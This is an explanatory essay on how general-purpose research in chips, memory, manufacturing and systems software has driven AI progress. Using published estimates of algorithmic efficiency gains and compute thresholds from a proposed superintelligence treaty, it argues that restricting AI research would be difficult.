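# How research outside AI speeds up AI, and why this makes AI research hard to restrict

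## What drives AI progress, and why limits on it reach into research

Restrictions on AI research are rules, most of them still proposals, that would monitor or forbid work likely to make artificial intelligence more capable. They extend the simpler idea of limiting how much computation anyone may use to build an AI system. Large amounts of computation require many specialised chips, which governments can in principle find and count. But AI systems also improve because people discover better methods, and many of those methods started as work on something else. The processors that run today's AI descend from chips for video games, and the software around them draws on operating systems and decades of work on numerical algorithms. A rule would miss this work if it covered only research with "AI" in its title, and broadening the rule to include it would also bring in much of computer science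 and parts of mathematics and physics.

Many who call for such rules worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all kinds of thinking, because they doubt that anyone will know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, presents a draft treaty based on this concern. The treaty pairs a cap on computation with limits on research because of how AI systems improve.

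### Compute, data and algorithms

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running a great deal of text or other material through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly so that it predicts that material better. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and using the finished model is called inference. Training costs a huge amount before anyone uses the model. Inference costs little per answer, but its total cost grows with every question.

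The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the material a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

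FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs each second. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes them because a rule could cap either one. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them at full speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of full speed.

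The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers also measure improvements in methods, called algorithmic progress, in terms of compute. If a new method reaches a given score with half the compute, it counts as a twofold improvement, because a developer who adopts it has in effect doubled their compute. The term is a little misleading, since most ways of measuring algorithmic progress also pick up improvements in data.

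### How fast the methods improve

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and began with a scaling law, an equation that ties a model's error to its size and its data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants. They then added time to the equation by making each parameter or token count for more in later years, by a factor that grows exponentially, and estimated the growth rate by fitting the equation to the 231 models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is nearly a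 factor of three a year, and "three times a year" became the standard figure.

Ho and colleagues used the same data to estimate the effect of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that almost every language model now uses. It matched earlier designs with about 7.2 times less compute, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. On paper, all the improvements between 2014 and 2023 compounded to a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues advised caution about that number because they saw no gain that large in their data and suspected that some inventions help only in big models.

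In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion experimentally. They trained small networks and swapped out innovations from the past decade one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from the older LSTM design, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding figures from other papers for innovations they had not tested, the total savings at small scale stayed under a factor of 100.

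Varying the size of the networks revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at an easy level of performance to 29 times at a harder one. If that trend continues up to the amount of compute typical in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the advantage reaches 352 times. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla model introduced a correction to the balance between model size and data, which contributes another factor of 3.7 and also matters more in larger runs. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose value depends on scale.

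So a good part of what looked like steady invention may have come from buying more chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives a simple example. Suppose transformers are N times more efficient than LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times more efficient at 2025 scale. A developer who switched to transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would show a further tenfold "algorithmic" gain by 2025 without inventing anything.

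This evidence is limited. The networks in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusion about 2023 extrapolates from them across several orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, raises this problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Ho also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale alone does not explain. Better data might explain it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's public model design with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was only 1.57 times a year.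 However, these models were also tiny and the tests fairly easy, and Patel and Han think model research helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

Other recent estimates are far higher, partly because they measure something else. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after that model is built. For each of several score levels, the analysis fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. Compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of about 60. The overall forecast was 20, with a range from 2 to 200. A reader objected in the comments that the method is unreliable because its results run from about 2 to nearly 30,000, depending on the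 score level. When pressed for a forecast, however, the same reader gave one that implied a thirteenfold fall in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models directly and found factors from 2 to 400 a year, with a median near 10 and a similar warning about reliability. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is now 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

Catching up is quick in part because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of its training compute. Surpassing the best existing model seems to depend more on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.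 Methods common to the whole field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, again somewhat more than threefold a year. But the compute needed for a modest fixed score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell fiftyfold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms also improve the efficiency of inference around threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), combines that result with three studies of training to get about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. A limit on training compute does not prevent inference gains, which let the same chips run more copies of a model.

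### What happens to a fixed limit

A compute threshold is a legal limit on training compute, measured in FLOP. The MIRI draft would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. If methods improve by a factor g each year, then after t years a run at that limit achieves what would take 10^24 × g^t FLOP with today's methods. With g = 3, that is 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 2.7 × 10^25 after three. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so after two years at this rate, a developer could legally use the equivalent of more than twice that compute.

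The answer depends heavily on g:

| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | Worth after two years (FLOP) | Worth after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Only the gains that do not depend on scale in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, as Tadepalli annualises them | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small models | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, with compute growing | 4.4 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
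| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast for catching up | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |

These rates all come from periods without a cap, and a cap would change them. The figure of 2.1 depends on budgets that keep growing. If budgets were frozen, that source of improvement would stop, and the rate would be nearer the one in the first row until somebody found another invention as good as the transformer. The two highest rates are partly due to distillation, which needs a stronger model to copy. Existing models could still serve as teachers under a cap, so permitted runs might approach today's frontier quickly, but copying would not take them beyond it. It seems most likely that a cap would lose its effect quickly at first and more slowly later, although nobody has tested this.

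### From the limit to the research

The case for restricting research follows from this arithmetic. Regulators count FLOP because they can measure it, but the danger that concerns them comes from a model's capabilities. As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. One remedy is to lower the threshold every year. If methods improve threefold a year, the threshold would have to drop from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years, an amount a single H100 at full speed can perform in seven weeks. If they improve tenfold a year, it would have to drop to 10^19, which would take the same chip less than three hours. Both figures assume that the gains carry over to small runs, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many do not. As the threshold falls, the chips needed to reach it eventually become too few and too ordinary for anyone to track.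 The other remedy is to slow the improvement in methods, which means limiting research.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion from a different concern, that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up without any growth in compute. In Tadepalli's model, runaway acceleration requires AI to become both able to do more research tasks and cheaper to run, each fast enough. Cost reduction was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli suggests that anyone who wants to slow frontier AI should try to limit efficiency gains first.

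Perhaps, though, a limit on compute already limits research. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and they need a lot of them if most of the gains appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that such limits would make good ideas harder to recognise, because an invention that transforms a large model can look unremarkable in a small one. An OpenAI researcher cited by Ho describes the opposite problem, in which many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. Researchers therefore need expensive large-scale tests both to find good ideas and to rule out bad ones.

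Barnett checked this reply against history by adding up the compute used in the experiments that introduced 36 innovations in the training of two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 were faster ways of doing an identical calculation and used almost no compute in total, though some needed many chips for a short time. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 25,000 times below the limit in the MIRI draft.

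These counts leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed an idea at scale, so the compute actually used was higher. Among innovations that needed appreciable compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if that continues, the typical one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. However, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that recent algorithms favour large runs because developers were focused on making runs larger. Under a lasting limit, they might find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

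Much depends on whether skilled researchers can make up for missing compute, and the evidence conflicts. Tadepalli reports estimates by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is high when one input easily replaces the other and zero when it cannot. The estimate is 2.58 when it counts all the compute a laboratory uses for research, and about zero when it counts only experiments at the scale of the largest models. The reply therefore holds best for progress beyond the frontier. It is weaker for the threshold itself, because a laboratory that may legally use 10^24 FLOP can run nearly every experiment in Barnett's catalogue. Compute limits would probably slow the threshold's erosion without ending it, so a government that wants its threshold to last a decade or more has a reason to look at research.

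### General-purpose research and the adaptation step

Some of that research comes from other fields. General-purpose research is work whose stated aim is not AI but whose results AI researchers can use. They can seldom use those results unchanged, and modifying them for AI is called the adaptation step.

Byte-pair encoding shows the difference between general-purpose research and the adaptation step. The programmer Philip Gage published the algorithm in 1994 as a way to shrink computer files. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring bytes, replaces it everywhere with a single unused byte, and repeats. In 2016, Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at the University of Edinburgh adapted it to split text into tokens for translation software. Their version merges the most common pairs of characters into longer units, so that a frequent word becomes one token and a rare word becomes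 several. Barnett estimates that the Edinburgh experiments used 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards.

Anyone deciding which research to restrict has to ask what an advance was originally for, who adapted it to AI and how, how much AI gained from it, and whether a reviewer could have foreseen the use when the work was new. For byte-pair encoding, the first two questions are easy to answer. The gain is harder to establish. Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, but consider it highly uncertain. A reviewer in 1994 would have seen an article about file compression, and by 2016, when a reviewer would have recognised the work as AI research, the underlying idea had been in print for 22 years.

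## Chips made for games and phones

Like byte-pair encoding, AI hardware came from people working on something else, but it brought far larger gains. Today's AI processors descend from video-game chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs.

### From pixels to matrices

A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, and a game must give each one a colour dozens of times a second. A chip can usually calculate each pixel's colour without waiting for its neighbours, by running the same short program on different numbers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, devotes much of its circuitry to finishing one long chain of varied instructions quickly, partly by predicting which instruction comes next. A graphics chip can leave out that circuitry and fill the space with simple arithmetic units that all carry out the same instruction on different data.

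Most of this arithmetic is multiplying and adding. To turn or move an object in a scene, for example, the chip multiplies the coordinates of each corner by a small grid of numbers called a matrix.

A layer of a neural network needs the same operations. To compute each output, the chip multiplies every input by a parameter and adds up the results. Processing many sets of inputs together means multiplying two large matrices, where each entry of the answer combines one row of the first with one column of the second. The entries don't depend on each other, so the chip can compute them in parallel, as it does with pixels. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns gives nearly 17 million entries, about eight times the number of pixels on the screen.

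Early GPUs had separate circuits for the corners of shapes and for pixels. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia replaced these circuits in 2006 with a single set of cores that could do either job. Around the same time, Nvidia introduced CUDA, a system for writing general-purpose programs for its GPUs. Before that, researchers who wanted a GPU's speed often had to write their calculation as a drawing task. Nvidia promoted CUDA for scientific work such as physics simulation, and in 2008 it added circuits for the 64-bit numbers that many scientists need.

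A few university researchers then adapted these chips for AI. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained neural networks on GPUs up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core CPU. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, on 1.2 million images. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and computer vision researchers soon turned to neural networks.

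In a public lecture in Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally (2026), argued that computing power was what had been missing. The algorithms behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s, and large image collections existed by about 2009. Dally has an interest in this claim because Nvidia sells the chips, but the AlexNet team also expected faster GPUs and more data alone to improve their results.

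A reviewer who read the plans for the 2006 chip would have expected better games and perhaps faster physics calculations, not AI. By late 2010, people inside Nvidia could see the use for AI, and Dally had started the project that became cuDNN, the company's software library for neural networks. A limit on compute would not have covered AlexNet either. It was trained on two GTX 580s, which at full speed perform about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP in six days. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring training runs starting at 10^22 FLOP, roughly 6,000 times more.

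### Why memory often sets the speed

An arithmetic unit has nothing to do until its numbers arrive from memory. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes about 2n³ operations and involves 3n² numbers, counting the result. If each number occupies two bytes, the chip performs about n/3 operations for every byte it moves:

$$\frac{2n^3}{2 \times 3n^2} = \frac{n}{3}$$

An H100 can do 10^15 operations a second but reads only about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory, so it needs to do around 300 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes more than 1,300 operations per byte. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, so it can keep the chip busy.

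When a model serves a single user, by contrast, it produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch every parameter, multiply it once and add the result, so it does only one operation per byte fetched. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 18 milliseconds to read that much data but only 0.06 milliseconds to do the calculations, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together reduces the idle time, because the chip can use each parameter several times after fetching it. Software that reduces memory traffic also helps.

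Moving numbers also takes more energy than calculating with them. In Dally's round figures, a multiplication and addition uses about 1.5 picojoules on an older manufacturing process. Reading a number from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit uses about 5 picojoules, fetching it from across the chip uses about 50, and fetching it from off the chip uses roughly ten times that.

Game hardware had run into the same problem years before large language models. Makers of graphics memory had raised its speed by sending more bits per second down each wire, until memory consumed 15 to 20% of the power of one high-end AMD card. AMD, a rival of Nvidia, worked with the memory manufacturer Hynix to develop an alternative called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which runs each wire more slowly but uses many more wires (Smith, 2015, *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory*). Four stacks of HBM, each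 with 1,024 data wires carrying one gigabit a second, deliver a total of 512 gigabytes a second. The memory in Nvidia's GTX Titan X, a leading games card of the time, delivered 336 gigabytes a second and drew about twice the power.

Fitting in so many wires required new packaging, the technology that joins separate pieces of silicon into one component. The manufacturer stacks the memory chips and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stacks sit beside the processor on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries only wiring. According to KitGuru's *AMD started to work on HBM technology nearly a decade ago*, AMD began the work in 2006 or 2007, soon after it bought the graphics company ATI. AMD (2016) described its Fiji graphics chip as the first high-volume product with an interposer.

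Nvidia adopted HBM in its P100 data-centre GPU in 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the best bandwidth of that generation at 732 gigabytes a second, up from 333 in the previous one. Nvidia's games cards still use the cheaper graphics memory, so a technology that began in graphics now mainly serves data centres. HBM needed little adaptation for AI because neural networks, like games, benefit from faster memory. A reviewer in 2007 would have seen the research behind it as a way to make graphics cards run cooler.

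### Factories that phones helped to pay for

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon (lithography), and finer printing fits more transistors into the same area. Each new generation of factory equipment costs billions of dollars, which the manufacturer has to recover from sales. Phones supplied much of that money in the years after AlexNet. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, earned about half its revenue from smartphones around 2020. Apple's phone chips moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2018 and its 5-nanometre process in 2020, in each case two years before Nvidia's main data-centre chips reached the same generation. By then phone buyers had paid for the early production, when defects are most common.

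Smith notes that manufacturers could make even the interposer on old 65-nanometre equipment that earlier customers had already paid for. None of this research needed AI to justify it, and a reviewer who wanted to stop it from helping AI would have had to slow down phones and computers as well.

### What smaller transistors contributed

Smaller transistors account for surprisingly little of the gain in AI performance. Dally compared Nvidia's 2012 Kepler GPU with the Blackwell generation of about twelve years later and found a 5,000-fold increase in operations per second. The figure for matrix instructions below is what the other factors leave over:

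| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that multiply whole matrices | about 13 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 |
| Skipping parameters that are zero | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one GPU | 2 |

Slides from NVIDIA (2023) give a similar split for the decade to 2023, with 12.5 for the matrix instructions and 2.5 for smaller transistors.

A multiplier must combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Graphics needed 32 bits and science often needed 64, but neural networks work with far fewer. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format gives every group of 16 numbers its own scaling factor. It also clips the rare large values, which leaves finer steps for the common ones. Dally's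 team found that such clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

The matrix instructions also save energy, by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Each instruction on a GPU has an overhead of about 30 picojoules for fetching and decoding it and fetching the numbers it needs. That is 20 times the energy of a single multiplication and addition, which may be all the instruction does. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one instruction. These 128 operations use 110 picojoules, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the total. In Nvidia's current chips it is 11%.

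However, Dally's total overstates the hardware's progress because it compares 32-bit arithmetic with 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to such comparisons and find that they nearly double the apparent rate of progress. Across 102 data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, they find that 16-bit performance grew 62% a year. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, counts tensor cores separately and finds growth of 36% a year. Over ten years, these rates compound to factors of about 127 and 22. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that AI-specific circuits increased performance about sixfold, before any move to 8 or 4 bits.

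The remaining 22-fold gain is much larger than Dally's factor of three for transistors, which covers only the improvement in performance per watt from finer manufacturing. Chips also grew, drew more power and gained from better general design. Ordinary chip research therefore contributed more than Dally's table implies, though the changes made for neural networks probably contributed even more.

### What the same money will buy

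Performance per dollar matters more for a compute limit than the speed of any one chip, because it determines how many people can afford to reach the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, so the estimate leaves out the benefit of shorter formats. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training gains up to another factor of two.

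Rahman (2024) finds that leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find a rate of 55% a year for 16-bit arithmetic on the best Nvidia chip of each year. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown far more slowly, by 5 to 8% a year, so inference for a single user has become cheaper much more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP takes just over a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which their draft bans runs outright, takes about two years. The times are the same if the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their full 8-bit speed.

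If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the same $500,000 in constant money buys 3.3 times as much after three years and 7.3 times as much after five. The brackets show the results at 66% and 36% a year:

| Year of purchase | H100s' worth of chips | Days to 10^22 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 7.2 | 723 |
| 2028 | 53 | 2.2 (1.6–2.9) | 219 (158–288) |
| 2030 | 118 | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | 98 (57–155) |

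The buyer in 2028 or 2030 would be far over the 16-chip limit, because the draft caps computing power, not spending. Better chips still make a forbidden cluster cheaper and a permitted one easier to hide. By 2030, chips with the computing power of 16 H100s would cost about $68,000 and draw around 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, compared with 11 kilowatts for 16 H100s.

Better methods add to this. If they improve threefold a year, $500,000 worth of chips in 2028 would do in about eight days what takes the 2025 cluster two years. At the 1.57-fold yearly rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, it would take about eight weeks.

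### Whether chip research is still general-purpose

Most of the work described so far had aims other than AI, but Nvidia's accounts suggest that chip research no longer does. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 93%, from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives $9.8 billion for the company's graphics segment, which partly overlaps with data centres. A year earlier, games and PC graphics brought in less than 8% of the total, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*.

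The chips have changed as their customers have. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance, which matters for much scientific simulation, peaked among Nvidia's chips with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. AMD's best data-centre GPU of 2025 is about 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has evidently judged that it earns more by devoting chip area to neural networks. A reviewer could now fairly easily recognise work on a new 4-bit format or a larger tensor core as AI research, although Nvidia's games cards also use tensor cores to sharpen images.

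Manufacturing research is harder to classify. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 68% of its revenue from high-performance computing and 21% from smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing includes more than AI, so the 68% overstates AI's share. Smartphones' 21% of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue is about $9.8 billion, less than the $13.8 billion it spent on factories and equipment that quarter. Phones alone could not pay for this much investment. AI has also raised memory sales, and The Standard's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026) attributes a nearly ninefold rise in Samsung's expected quarterly profit to those sales.

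Spending on AI now funds much of the chip research that spending on phones and games once funded, though phones and games still use the results. A finer lithography process is still general-purpose in its effects, whoever funds it. The design of data-centre AI chips is no longer general-purpose research, because its stated aim is AI. A rule could restrict that design work and leave most other chip research alone, but it could not restrict lithography for AI chips without also restricting it for phones.

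### What a halt would cost outside AI

AI could still grow a good deal if all chip research stopped, because factories could keep making existing designs and companies could keep buying more of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and higher spending accounts for a factor of 1.7.

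Other users have less money to make up the difference. A laboratory that simulates the climate or a new material depends on getting more calculation from a fairly steady budget. The world's five fastest supercomputers in June 2025 all contained GPUs. Phone makers cannot simply add more chips, because the battery limits how much power a phone can use. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), a survey of more than 4,000 processors, found that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubled every three to four years. At that rate, after a five-year halt in progress, each calculation would use 2.4 to 3.2 times as much energy as it otherwise would. For AI chips, whose efficiency improves by 40% a year, the factor would be 5.4.

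The loss would grow with the length of the halt until chips would have stopped improving anyway. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a study of the physical limits of current transistor technology, gives a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving after a 207-fold gain over the H100. If efficiency rose 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in about 16 years. A ban lasting several decades, which some supporters of a halt on superintelligence consider necessary, could therefore deprive everyone else of most of the improvement left in this technology.

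Halting only AI-specific chip design would do far less harm outside AI. Climate models gain little from 4-bit arithmetic, and phones do not need HBM. The halt might even help some scientists, if chip designers restored some of the chip area that 64-bit circuits have lost. But it would not stop improvements in manufacturing, which would continue to benefit AI chips.

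## Systems research: moving and storing data more efficiently

Engineers can also compensate for slow memory with software that fetches fewer numbers from it. Systems researchers had worked on this problem for decades before anyone trained a large neural network. Their field covers the hardware and software that other programs run on: operating systems, which share a computer's processor and memory among programs; compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip; databases; networks; and computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. Much of their work makes existing systems faster. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed five leading conferences on systems, networking and databases and found that more than a third of the papers offered a faster or more efficient algorithm as their main contribution.

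### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a transformer in which each token draws on other tokens. For every token, the network computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first, and the value holds what the second token contributes. With N tokens and lists of length d, the queries, keys and values form three matrices, Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns:

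$$S = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

S is a table with a score for every pair of tokens, so it has N² entries. The softmax step takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The last step uses those weights to average the values. A model repeats this in several parallel "heads" in each layer.

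For 32,768 tokens, the table has more than a billion entries and takes 2.1 gigabytes per head. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) worked with Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Its main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers up to 2 terabytes a second. The chip also has memory about ten times faster beside its arithmetic units, but only about 20 megabytes of it. The table doesn't fit there, so standard software wrote S to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote P to main memory, and read that back to multiply it by V.

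Each of those four transfers moves two bytes per entry, for a total of 8 bytes. The two matrix multiplications take 4d operations per entry, or 256 when d = 64. That is 32 operations per byte moved, while an H100 needs about 300 to run at full speed. Moving the table would therefore take about nine times as long as the multiplications.

FlashAttention never writes the table to main memory. The software cuts Q, K and V into blocks that fit in the fast memory, computes one small tile of S at a time, uses it at once and discards it. This is tiling, and the softmax makes it awkward, because each weight depends on the total of a whole row and a tile contains only part of the row. FlashAttention solves this with a running total. To keep the exponentials from growing too large for the chip's number format, the software subtracts the row's largest score so far, m, from every score. When a block brings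 a larger score, the software rescales the old total ℓ before adding the new terms:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = e^{m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell_{\text{old}} + \sum_{j \in \text{block}} e^{s_j - m_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a row has the scores 2, 1 and 4, and the first block holds only the 2 and the 1. The largest score so far is 2, so the total is e⁰ + e⁻¹, or 1.368. When the software reaches the 4, it multiplies 1.368 by e⁻², which gives 0.185, and adds e⁰ for the new score, which makes 1.185. Computing the whole row at once gives e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁰, also 1.185. The software also multiplies the partial output by e⁻², so the final answer is exact.

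Training needs the table a second time to work out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recomputes it from the blocks instead of storing it. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention did about 13% more arithmetic but cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

The principle comes from work on disks. In 1988 Alok Aggarwal and Jeffrey Vitter analysed how to sort a file too large for a computer's memory, and counted transfers between disk and memory instead of comparisons. Dao and colleagues cite that paper and count transfers in the same way. Standard attention makes on the order of Nd + N² accesses to main memory, and FlashAttention on the order of N²d²/M, where M is the size of the fast memory. Since M is usually many times larger than d², FlashAttention makes fewer accesses, up to nine times fewer in their tests. They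 also proved that no exact method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every size of fast memory. Tiling and recomputation were established techniques, and programmers had already used less data transfer in database joins, image processing and linear algebra.

A reviewer in 1988 would have needed foresight to see that a paper about sorting files would matter to AI. The FlashAttention paper's relevance to AI was obvious in 2022, because its abstract begins with transformers.

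The attention step ran up to 7.6 times faster. Whole training runs sped up less, because attention is only part of the computation. Training a small GPT-2 took 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using the popular Hugging Face software and 4.7 days using Nvidia's better-tuned Megatron. For BERT, an older model trained on short passages, the time fell only from 20 minutes to 17.4. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports a typical speedup of two to three times and notes that the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the input's length.

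Each new chip has needed a new version of FlashAttention. According to lecture slides by Dao (2026), FlashAttention-2 reached 70% of the A100's peak speed but only 35 to 40% of the H100's, and a third version written for the H100 ran 1.6 to 3 times faster. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) was designed for Nvidia's B200. The B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but its circuits for exponentials are no faster, so for a typical tile the softmax now takes as many clock cycles as the multiplication.

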